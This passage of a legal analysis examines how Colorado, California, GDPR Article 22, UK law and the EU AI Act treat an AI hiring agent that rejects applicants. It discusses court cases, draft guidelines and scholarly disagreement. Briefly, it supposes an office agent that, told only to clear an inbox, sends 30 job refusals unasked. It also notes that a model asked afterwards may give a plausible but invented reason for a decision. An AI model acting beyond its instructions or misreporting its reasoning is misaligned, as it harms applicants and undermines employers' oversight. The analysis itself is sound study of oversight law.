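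SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, asked Colorado to go further and recognise that automated sorting of cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. That would not hold for the hiring agent if it rejected the applications it didn't send to a human, because its sorting would then decide the outcome for those applicants.

None of this is in force yet. Staney wrote on 3 December 2026 that the adopted rules were still not final. The AI company x.AI sued over the 2024 Act in April, and enforcement has been suspended since then, as Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Staney says the court order lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Even then, only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and until 2030 he must normally give companies 60 days to fix a fixable violation. His office has told businesses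 it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. A federal bill to override such state laws was stuck in committee in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026).

### California and the absent human

The California Privacy Protection Agency chose a different threshold. Its regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply when a business uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. They define ADMT as computer technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement.

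A person counts as involved only if she does three things, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) sets out in *A view from DC*:

- she knows how to interpret and use the output
- she reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- she has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

Coverage under California's privacy law depends almost not at all on the kind of output a system produces. The law clearly covers the unattended hiring agent, whether it produces scores, prose or only letters, because the agent uses computation to replace the recruiter. A small employer may still be exempt, because the law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or handling the personal information of 100,000 people or households. Colorado's Act has no such limit.

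Earlier drafts were broader. A March 2024 draft from the CPPA covered technology that used computation "to execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". A tool that strongly guided a recruiter could have qualified under "substantially facilitate" even if she did her job properly. "Execute a decision" describes what an agent does when it sends 288 refusals, regardless of who chose the recipients, though it would also have described an ordinary mail merge.

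The main complaint was that the definition was too broad. Commenters said it could cover spreadsheets, calculators and nearly all common business software, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. In February 2025 the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), asked the agency to limit opt-outs to significant decisions made without human involvement. The agency revised the rules that spring, and its board approved a version close to that request in July. The agency also removed an example about using a spreadsheet to decide who gets promoted, although the rules can still cover a spreadsheet that replaces human judgement.

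The agency also removed every reference to artificial intelligence. One commenter worried that companies would now claim their algorithms were "actually AI" and therefore exempt. The CPPA replied that the rules apply to any technology that does what the definition describes. An employer therefore can't avoid the rules by calling its software an agent.

If the recruiter understands what the agent's list means, studies it alongside the CVs and can change it, the agent is not ADMT and the employer owes none of the duties. The four-second approval should fail this test, because nobody can analyse 300 cases in four seconds. The requirement to know how to interpret the output could also matter a good deal with agents, because a recruiter who doesn't know that the agent treated German as compulsory doesn't really know what its list of 12 means.

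A more realistic recruiter falls between the two. Suppose she spends an hour on the 12 people the agent recommends inviting and never opens the other 288 files. She is involved in those 12 decisions, but the rules concern decisions about individual consumers and expressly include denials, so on a natural reading the agent made the other 288 decisions without her. An employer that describes its process as "reviewed by a recruiter" might not notice that she reviewed only the proposed invitations.

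### Which human is worth paying for

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) complained that Colorado's "non-de minimis factor" is a much lower threshold than California's. The lenient standard in the rules has narrowed the gap, but the two laws still treat the same recruiter differently.

| How the employer uses the agent | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| It works alone and refuses 288 people | Covered | Covered |
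| A recruiter approves the batch in four seconds | Covered; she has no evidence to rebut the presumption | Covered, though the employer may claim otherwise |
| A recruiter studies all 300 applications and the agent's output, then decides | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this | Outside |
| It writes purely factual files, and a recruiter decides | Probably excluded | Outside |
| It only sends letters after a recruiter decides | Excluded | Outside |

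In California a covered employer must notify applicants before it uses the system and, on request, tell them how the system reached its result. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a human, unless the hiring tool solely assesses ability to do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate. An agent that browses applicants' public profiles may not meet the "solely" condition. None of these duties apply if a suitable person is involved, so the employer has a strong reason to appoint one. It has a weaker reason to make sure that person reads anything, because the definition contains no presumption like Colorado's and the employer is the first to judge whether the person did enough.

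An employer gains less by adding a person under Colorado's law. A recruiter who only approves the batch doesn't change what the law requires, so an employer that won't pay for 15 hours of reading may as well let the agent run alone, send the notices and wait for applicants to request a human review. If ten of the 288 do, and each review takes half an hour, the employer spends five hours instead of 15. This is more honest than a four-second approval, but no person reviews the other 278 applications, and applicants whom the agent confused with somebody else may not know to ask.

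## In a chain of automated steps, which one is the "decision" under data protection law?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, whatever kind of software makes them. An employer therefore can't avoid Article 22 by proving that its agent isn't a scoring tool, or that a refusal isn't an output. The preamble to the GDPR gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

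There are three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

An agent takes many steps before anyone learns the outcome, and Article 22 doesn't define "decision". If the decision about a job applicant is the recruiter's approval of the batch, a person took part in it, however briefly, but nobody did if it is something the agent did 30 steps earlier. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has ruled on a similar problem, though it involved a credit score and two companies.

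### SCHUFA and the missing decision-maker

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

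In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The Wiesbaden court saw that if SCHUFA's score did not count as a decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation but could not make anyone provide it. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender, which had made the decision, couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

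The CJEU agreed that this would leave a gap in protection and make Article 22 easy to circumvent. On 7 December 2023, it ruled that a score is itself a decision, rather than a mere "preparatory act", when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in making, performing or ending a contract. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It found the effect on OQ significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court dealt with the automation condition in one paragraph because nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.

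That paragraph matters a lot for agents. The CJEU never examined whether anyone at the bank had read OQ's file. Because the score was already the decision, nothing the bank's staff did afterwards could change the fact that it was solely automated.

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a German legal blog, points out that calling the score a decision was the least obvious part of the ruling, and that the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders behave. If lenders had often ignored low scores, the result could have been different. The court also gave no percentage, so it isn't clear how often a company has to follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it.

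The CJEU held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if the person affected never invokes it. Employers who wait for complaints may therefore already be in breach.

### Step 6, step 40 or the recruiter's click

Most of the hiring agent's 40 steps per applicant are not decisions in this sense. When the agent turns the advertisement into criteria, it hasn't yet looked at any applicant, although a mistake there can affect all of them. Summarising a CV isn't a decision unless the result depends on the summary. The applicant notices the refusal email, but by then the agent has usually settled the outcome.

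It makes more sense to treat the step at which she loses her chance of the job as the decision. Suppose that at step 6 the agent compares her CV with the criteria and marks her as unsuitable because she has no German. The other 34 steps go ahead, including an interview by chat, but none of them can remove the mark. No human took part in step 6, and it determined whether she could get the job. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, it is a decision even if the employer calls it a filter.

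If step 6 only takes five points out of 100 off her score, and she can make them up in the interview, then it is one input among many. The decision comes later, probably when the agent adds up the points and applies a cutoff. A test that counts a step as a decision whenever reversing it would have changed the result is too broad, because almost every step would qualify for an applicant who missed the cutoff by one point. The CJEU looked at the general pattern, which was that a low score nearly always led to a refusal. A mark that always leads to a refusal clearly fits that pattern, but a five-point deduction probably doesn't.

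An employer that wants to stay outside Article 22 needs a person at step 6 as well as at the end. Suppose 60 of the 300 applicants pass step 6, and a recruiter spends three hours reading all 60 files before she picks 12. A human decided the outcome for those 60 people, but step 6 rejected the other 240 before she saw their files.

A refused applicant can argue that the recruiter's four-second approval of the whole batch isn't real involvement, which is roughly what Dutch judges decided about some of Uber's reviewers. Or she can argue that the approval is irrelevant, because the agent's list was already the decision and the recruiter drew strongly on it.

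The argument about the list could go much further. Suppose the agent proposes 288 refusals, and the recruiter reads every file and rejects three of them. She has followed the agent 99% of the time, so its list might count as the decision even though she did her job properly. That seems harsh if she agreed because the agent was right, and the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint about Colorado's presumption.

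The employer can reasonably respond that the CJEU case involved three parties, and that the court was worried the bank couldn't explain a score another company had calculated. Here one employer runs the agent, employs the recruiter and holds the records, so that problem doesn't arise. A court could reasonably ignore the list and examine only how much the recruiter did. But this argument doesn't help the employer with the 240 people the recruiter never saw.

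It is also weaker if an outside company runs the agent and sends the employer a list of names. If that company decides for itself why and how to use applicants' data, it is in much the same position as SCHUFA and owes applicants an explanation directly. If the company only follows the employer's instructions, the employer remains responsible.

### Explaining a route that the agent chose

An organisation that makes decisions covered by Article 22 must tell people that it does and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what a person can demand after the decision.

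A mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was fine. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, then decided that the agency had done enough, even though it had disclosed nothing more.

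CK went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the intervals behind those values. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

The CJEU instead held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the organisation can't use the complexity of the process as an excuse. The court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

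Under this ruling, an employer that uses an agent can't explain a decision just by sending the applicant her 40-entry log. But the employer needs the log to write a proper explanation, because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied". A scoring tool puts everyone through the same formula, so one standard text with different numbers could serve all 288 people. An agent might look up three web pages about one applicant and none about the next, so neither could learn what happened from a paragraph on the careers page about "skills and experience".

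A good explanation for the applicant without German would be short. The employer could tell her that the agent used her CV, her interview answers and one public profile, that it treated German as required, and that she would probably have been invited if her CV had mentioned German. To do this, the employer needs a record, made at the time, of what the agent checked and what it did as a result.

Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute, because a language model will usually produce a plausible reason whether or not it had anything to do with the refusal. CK's case shows the risk for the employer, since the CJEU said the agency had to explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had described to her.

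The claim that she "would probably have been invited" also needs evidence. The employer could add German to her CV and run the agent again, but one repeat proves very little, because agents can take different steps each time and the web pages may have changed. Suppose the agent invites her in one of 20 runs with the original CV and in 14 of 20 with German added. That is good evidence that German mattered, but it also shows that chance played some part, which the employer may be reluctant to say in a letter.

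The GDPR also requires the employer to give information about the logic when it collects the data, before the agent has chosen its steps. The employer can then describe the agent's goal, the criteria, the kinds of sources the agent may use and the points at which it can reject someone. An employer that can't describe these things has probably given the agent too much freedom.

If the agent has confused the applicant with a namesake, she needs the general right of access to one's data, which the CJEU noted covers checking whether data are correct. She could ask for everything the employer holds on her, find the report of a dismissal for theft and have it corrected. But the report is about somebody else, whose privacy also counts. An organisation that believes an answer would reveal another person's data or a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which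 then weighs the interests on each side, rather than refuse to tell her anything.

### When an employer may let the agent decide

An agent that falls under Article 22 can still be lawful if one of the exceptions applies. The contract exception looks the most promising for recruitment. In guidelines adopted in 2017, European data protection regulators accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift them. An employer with 300 has a much weaker case, since a recruiter can read them in 15 hours. Consent is doubtful too, because applicants who want the job aren't really free to refuse. An agent that rejects 288 people by itself is therefore probably unlawful in the EU at present, unless a national law authorises it.

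Agents also make it harder to comply with the rules on sensitive data. Even where an exception applies, Article 22 forbids decisions based on data about matters such as health, religion or trade union membership, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. An agent that searches the web will find more of this data than a scoring tool that reads only CVs, for example in a church newsletter or a photo from a strike, and the employer will have to show that none of it affected the result.

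In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the contract exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would replace the right "not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make them under certain conditions. More importantly, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The employer could therefore rely on the exception even if a recruiter could do the same work in 15 hours.

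*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed changes to four earlier disputes about workers' data. The study concluded that Uber could have argued that it needed automated fraud detection to perform its contracts with drivers, even if a human could have made the same decisions. The institute is not neutral, but the proposed wording supports this reading.

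The proposal wouldn't take agents outside Article 22. The words "decision" and "solely" would stay, SCHUFA would still apply, and a refused applicant could still ask for human intervention and contest the result. But an employer would find it much easier to argue that it was allowed to use the agent.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted part of the plan. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found in March that the Council's first compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and the right but moves the Commission's main point into the preamble. That point is that an organisation relying on the contract exception would not have to show that only a machine could take the decision. A preamble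 is less prominent than an article, but courts use preambles to interpret EU laws, as the CJEU did in SCHUFA, so the effect for the hiring agent could be nearly the same as if the article had changed.

The Commission also wanted to let organisations reject people's requests for their own personal data if they made them for purposes other than data protection. Turki gives the example of an employee collecting evidence for a dispute with her employer. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination would have the same problem, since the employer holds the agent's logs. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) is narrower, because the organisation would have to demonstrate an "abusive intention". However, its examples of abuse include requests intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", and some employers would surely try to stretch that to cover an applicant preparing a claim.

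The governments agreed their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament should have its own position in February. Negotiations between the two can't start until then (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Parliament first has many proposed amendments to work through. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* of the Parliament's members. For now, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

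### Britain has already relaxed the rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. The four-second approval should not count as meaningful involvement, so an employer can't use it to avoid the rules.

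Escaping these rules matters less than it used to, though. A British employer no longer needs a contract, consent or a special law before it lets software make most significant decisions. It still needs a lawful ground for using the data, as it would for any other use, and Article 22C requires it to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The hiring agent can therefore reject 288 people in Britain if the employer meets these conditions.

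Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data. The employer then needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority. If an agent reads about a health condition on an applicant's blog at step 19 and takes it into account, the stricter rule applies to her refusal but not to those of the applicants before and after her. The employer might not know this unless it checked the log.

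Article 22D lets ministers decide by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement or as a significant effect, so the legal test could change without a new Act. SCHUFA was decided after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but need not follow it. They would probably reach the same result on the agent's early filter, because it is hard to see how a recruiter could be meaningfully involved in refusing people whose applications she never received.

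The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) suspects that many employers are automating decisions without realising it. Under the new articles, those employers owe applicants all four safeguards. An employer that believes its software only gives advice is unlikely to have told anyone how to contest the software's decision.

In its report on agents, the ICO says organisations are responsible for what their agents do with personal information. It also warns against describing an agent's purpose so broadly that the agent can do almost anything. "Find us the best person" is that broad, and would give the employer very little to put in a notice to applicants.

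### Will privacy law govern agents?

Some people expect rules like these to matter more for agents than AI-specific laws, and Min gives two reasons in *The ADM moment*, published by a professional association for privacy specialists. First, AI laws require checks on a system as it enters the market, whereas privacy law applies whenever somebody processes personal data, so it still covers an agent whose behaviour changes. Second, AI laws require human oversight to prevent mistakes, a reason that will become less persuasive as AI becomes more accurate than people. Privacy law, on this account, protects people's control over their own lives, a purpose that doesn't depend on the machine's accuracy.

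Regulators are moving in this direction. Min notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action.

Australia is about to introduce a wider test than Europe's. From 10 December 2026, as Min explains, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must set out in their privacy policies what part software plays in important decisions about people. The duty applies if a program working with personal information makes such a decision or does enough to "substantially contribute" to one, even if a human makes the final choice. It therefore covers the hiring agent whether a recruiter checks its work carefully, carelessly or not at all, and nobody has to work out which of the 40 steps was the decision. But the employer only has to publish a general description.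 The duty doesn't entitle the refused applicant to an explanation of her own case or to a review by a human.

Min makes a good point about timing. If the hiring agent starts consulting a new website halfway through a recruitment round, the GDPR's rules on accuracy and on collecting no more data than necessary apply to that search immediately, whatever anyone approved beforehand. The EU AI Act may be less static than Min suggests, since it also puts duties on the companies that use a system.

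The principle that people should have control over their lives may well survive better AI, but legislators have been willing to weaken the rules based on it. Britain has already dropped the general prohibition on automated decisions, and the Commission wants the EU to accept those that a human could easily have made. This makes the principle a less convincing basis for Min's prediction that the rules will not "waver" as AI improves.

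Agents also do a great deal that privacy law doesn't cover. *AI Agents Under EU Law* matches common types of agent with the European laws their actions trigger. For a recruitment agent, it lists Article 22 along with the AI Act. For an agent that writes and deploys software, it lists a transparency rule in the AI Act and, for some products, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital goods. Such an agent can crash a company's systems without processing anyone's personal data.

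Article 22 is narrower still, because the decision must also affect a person significantly. If the hiring agent moves an interview from Tuesday to Wednesday, it uses personal data, so the GDPR's general rules apply, but the change usually isn't significant enough for Article 22. The GDPR also protects people, not companies. If the employer used the same agent to award a cleaning contract, and it rejected 288 companies by the same 40 steps with the same mistakes, none except any sole traders could use Article 22 to demand human intervention or an explanation.

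## Is an agent a high-risk system under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act is closer to a product safety law than to a privacy law. It places most duties on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and lighter ones on the deployer, which uses it. The most demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The provider has to work out whether its system is high-risk before selling it, so the hiring agent is classified before it handles any applications.

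Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. The system must work out from its input what to produce, and its outputs must be capable of influencing a physical or virtual environment. The Act gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. The hiring agent easily fits this definition because it infers each step from what it has found so far, its emails are content, and its refusals are decisions. The listed outputs are only examples, so an employer would gain little by arguing, as it might in New York, that a refusal isn't the right kind of output.

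The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* accepts that the Act has no separate category for agents but calls the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents". It describes officials' thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU law already requires an outside body to check. Office agents that are high-risk will mostly qualify under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses.

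### How a provider classifies its system

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain each step. They aren't binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July, and in September the Commission's status page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described them as a draft. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for adoption. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

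The provider starts with the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Annex III names eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and lists particular uses within each. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of those uses. For example, point 4(a) covers systems meant for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, or evaluating candidates.

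The agent stays high-risk under the EU AI Act whether a recruiter properly studies all 300 applications or approves the batch in four seconds. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement can't change what a system is for, so it "has no effect on the classification". In California, by contrast, an employer can take its agent outside the privacy rules by having the recruiter properly study every application.

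The provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if it intends the system to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications
- improve the result of work a human has already completed, such as polishing a finished text
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
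- perform a preparatory task before an assessment, such as indexing files

The idea behind these exemptions is that such a system doesn't "materially influence" a decision. According to the Act's preamble, this means having no impact on the substance, and therefore the outcome, of decision-making, "whether human or automated". Because automated decisions count too, a provider can't claim an exemption by arguing that there was no human decision for its agent to influence.

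Colorado uses the same phrase, but there it concerns what an employer did with the output. The EU provider has to apply it in advance, possibly before anyone has used the system. The Commission isn't very precise about how much influence is too much. Its draft also uses "appreciably" and "meaningfully" without explaining whether these words set the same threshold.

A system that profiles people, which under the GDPR means evaluating them automatically, doesn't qualify for any of the exemptions. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it needn't involve a judgement or prediction. But most of what an employer would want from a hiring tool involves judgements or predictions about applicants.

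The provider makes this assessment itself. If it claims an exemption, the European Commission expects a written record of the system's purpose, why Annex III covers it, which exemption applies and why the system doesn't profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the record, overrule the provider, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

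Requiring providers to register exemptions is an improvement on New York, where an employer can decide privately that the law doesn't apply. However, the requirement covers only providers that acknowledge their system falls within Annex III, so a provider that thinks Annex III doesn't cover its agent registers nothing.

### Forty harmless steps

A provider could try to exempt an agent one step at a time. According to *Employment*, a page of worked examples from the European Commission, several of the hiring agent's likely steps qualify for an exemption when a separate product performs each one. These steps include checking a professional licence against an official register, scheduling interviews and acknowledging applications by email.

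Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider must classify several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a larger one and together materially influence a decision about a person. The parts then lose any exemption they would have had alone. The Commission expressly extends this rule to "agentic AI systems" whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

Another paragraph of the draft goes further and denies the exemptions to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whether or not it influences a decision. (Its cross-reference is to the wrong paragraph, one about the meaning of "natural persons".) Taken literally, this would make an ordinary interview scheduler high-risk as soon as an agent used it. The Commission can't quite mean this, because it also says that procedural functions can keep their exemption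 if they are "genuinely separable" and don't feed into the decision. A calendar tool that the 12 invited applicants use afterwards should pass that test, unless it closes the file of anybody who doesn't reply within a day.

The Act has no rule for counting systems, so a provider could argue in court that its agent is really 40 small systems. That argument would be hard to make if the provider sold them together, under one name, for filling vacancies.

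### An agent sold for hiring

The hiring agent is clearly high-risk if its provider sells it for recruitment. The European Commission's separate examples of high-risk systems include tools that rank CVs, score interview answers, search social media for candidates and run background checks, and the hiring agent does some version of each. The CV-ranking tool is high-risk even though recruiters keep full discretion to overrule it. The agent also profiles applicants, so its provider can't claim an exemption.

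The Commission's draft exempts a tool that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has supplied, but not one that works out the necessary qualifications itself. The hiring agent does this when it mistakenly turns "German an advantage" into a requirement. That step probably isn't a decision under the GDPR, but it is part of what makes the system high-risk under the AI Act.

Annex III also covers some hiring that American laws leave out. An agent that searches for people who never applied is high-risk, although New York's audit rules don't apply to that search and Colorado's law probably doesn't either. An agent that chooses freelancers is also high-risk, as is one that meaningfully affects who sees a vacancy. An agent that compares bids for a cleaning contract isn't high-risk unless, in practice, it judges a self-employed cleaner rather than her bid.

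### An office agent that a recruiter points at applications

Many agents are not specific to hiring. Suppose a vendor sells an office agent that reads email, edits documents and uses a browser, and a recruiter tells it to go through 300 applications and reject the weak ones.

The European Commission's draft puts much of the responsibility on the vendor. It treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the vendor presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An agent advertised for every kind of office work would therefore be high-risk. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service wouldn't change that if the vendor's demonstration video showed the agent sorting CVs.

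This reading stretches the Act a little. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and it treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose. A vendor could therefore argue that the Commission has used foreseeability to widen the intended purpose. That argument is weak if the vendor advertised its agent for all tasks, which would include hiring, but stronger if its materials describe particular tasks and never mention recruitment.

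Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft's clarity on this point, but they make its test sound stricter than it is. They say a bare disclaimer fails if the vendor's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Under that test, hardly any vendor could keep a general agent out of the high-risk class, because almost any capable agent can read CVs. But in the draft, a disclaimer fails if the vendor's overall presentation "effectively provides for or promotes" such uses. A vendor that clearly and genuinely excludes hiring in all its materials should be able to stay out of the high-risk class.

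DLA Piper argues that the user is responsible because whoever decides how to use a general tool defines its intended purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use intended "by the provider". The user instead becomes responsible under Article 25(1), which gives a deployer the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk.

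The EU amended Article 25 in 2026 to help these new providers. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one.

The vendor's own marketing therefore largely decides who is responsible:

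| How the vendor presents its office agent | Is the agent already high-risk? | Who has the provider's duties when a recruiter uses it for hiring? |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for all office work, with no exclusions | Yes, under the draft | The vendor |
| Terms forbid hiring, but advertisements show recruiters using it | Yes, under the draft | The vendor |
| Only for bookkeeping, with no mention of hiring | No | The employer, with help from the vendor |
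| Hiring clearly excluded in all materials | No | The employer, without a right to help |

In the last row, the employer becomes the provider of software it didn't write, and the exclusion that makes it the provider also releases the vendor from having to help. The employer probably can't comply, so in practice it can't lawfully use that agent for hiring once the rules apply. This seems fair when the vendor has told it not to use the agent that way. But the employer may not know it has become a provider, and if nobody carries out the provider's duties, they do little for a refused applicant.

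It also isn't clear how much a recruiter has to do to change a system's purpose. An employer that connects the agent to its applicant database and writes standing instructions has surely done enough, but a recruiter who once pastes in three CVs may not have. The European Commission will need to address this in the separate guidelines it is preparing on Article 25.

Unlike a scoring tool, an agent can also start screening job applicants without being asked to. Suppose the recruiter only tells the office agent to clear her inbox, which contains 30 job applications, and it sends 30 refusals. The vendor ruled out using the agent for hiring, and the recruiter didn't ask it to reject anyone. Article 25 depends on somebody having changed the agent's purpose, and it's hard to say who did. A regulator would probably blame the employer for giving the agent access to an inbox where applications arrive,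 but the Act doesn't clearly support this. The GDPR would still apply to the refusals.

### An agent that only sorts and summarises CVs

A provider might limit the agent to sorting and summarising CVs for a recruiter. Whether the agent is high-risk then depends on the criteria it uses to sort them.

The European Commission would exempt a system that extracts information from CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search. (It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the exemption for preparatory tasks, which is another error in the draft.) It would also exempt software that only converts file formats or puts degrees into standard categories, but not a system that scores applications or writes competence profiles that affect who reaches the shortlist.

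The exemption therefore covers sorting by surname but not by "fit". Filtering by years of experience is harder to classify. In one of the Commission's high-risk examples, recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience, and a tool searches professional sites, job boards and the agency's own CVs and returns a shortlist. But a recruiter who types the same criteria into the exempt database also gets a shortlist. The difference is small, though the Commission may think that the first tool selects people while the database only finds matches. If 40 of 300 CVs mention German, a search for that word leaves out 260 people in both cases.

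A system can use the exemption for preparatory tasks only if its output is a general input to the decision, such as a reference to the relevant rules, rather than a recommendation or evaluation in a particular case. A system that summarizes an application by repeating the applicant's jobs and dates resembles software that displays an unaltered employment history, and the European Commission thinks such software may fall outside Annex III altogether. But a summary also leaves things out, so it can affect the decision without stating an opinion. If it omits a year the applicant worked in Hamburg, for example, the applicant may not get the job.

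Human involvement can help the provider because it may show that the system's task is preparatory. A recruiter who reads the CV alongside the summary will notice Hamburg. But the provider would have to design and describe the product for that use, and couldn't just add a sentence telling recruiters to check everything.

The remark that an applicant "communicates clearly but seems unsure about logistics" is riskier in the EU than in Colorado, where the employer loses an exclusion only if the remark materially influenced the outcome. In the EU, the remark looks like profiling, which removes the exemption even if nobody reads the remark. The provider could reply that profiling depends on the objective of the processing, and that it never set out to evaluate anyone. That argument might work for a stray sentence in one file out of 300, but not if the agent writes such remarks in most files and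 the provider knows it.

Even a purely factual version can later become part of a high-risk system. If the employer feeds its summaries into a separate tool that scores applicants, the rule on combined systems applies to the whole arrangement.

### What the scholars disagree about

Three papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about how well the Act deals with agents, but they disagree less about its scope than those conclusions suggest.

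*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues convincingly that an agent satisfies every element of the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). It goes too far, though, in claiming that the words about influencing environments capture "exactly what distinguishes agents" from models that only write text. A recommendation can also influence an environment, so a tool that ranks CVs meets the same condition. The definition is broad enough to cover agents without singling them out.

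Osmond and Jego object that the Act's definition of an AI system misses what makes a system an agent. They deny that autonomy comes in degrees, so they call the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" a profound misunderstanding. Even if they are right about the engineering, the phrase sets no minimum level of autonomy, so it doesn't exclude any agent from the definition.

They also regard a fixed "intended purpose" as the Act's basic flaw, because a developer can't foresee the steps an agent will take. But the intended purpose is the use the system is meant for, and the provider can state that without predicting the steps. A company that sells a hiring agent knows what it is for, even if it doesn't know that the agent will open a church newsletter at step 19. The objection is much stronger for the office agent that found job applications in an inbox, because the use itself was unforeseen.

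Their third objection is that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down when a company takes a freely available language model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. *AI Agents Under EU Law* answers this well. The Act regulates the model and the agent separately, and different companies can be responsible for each. In the example, the company that built the loop has made a new AI system, so it is both the provider and the deployer of that system.

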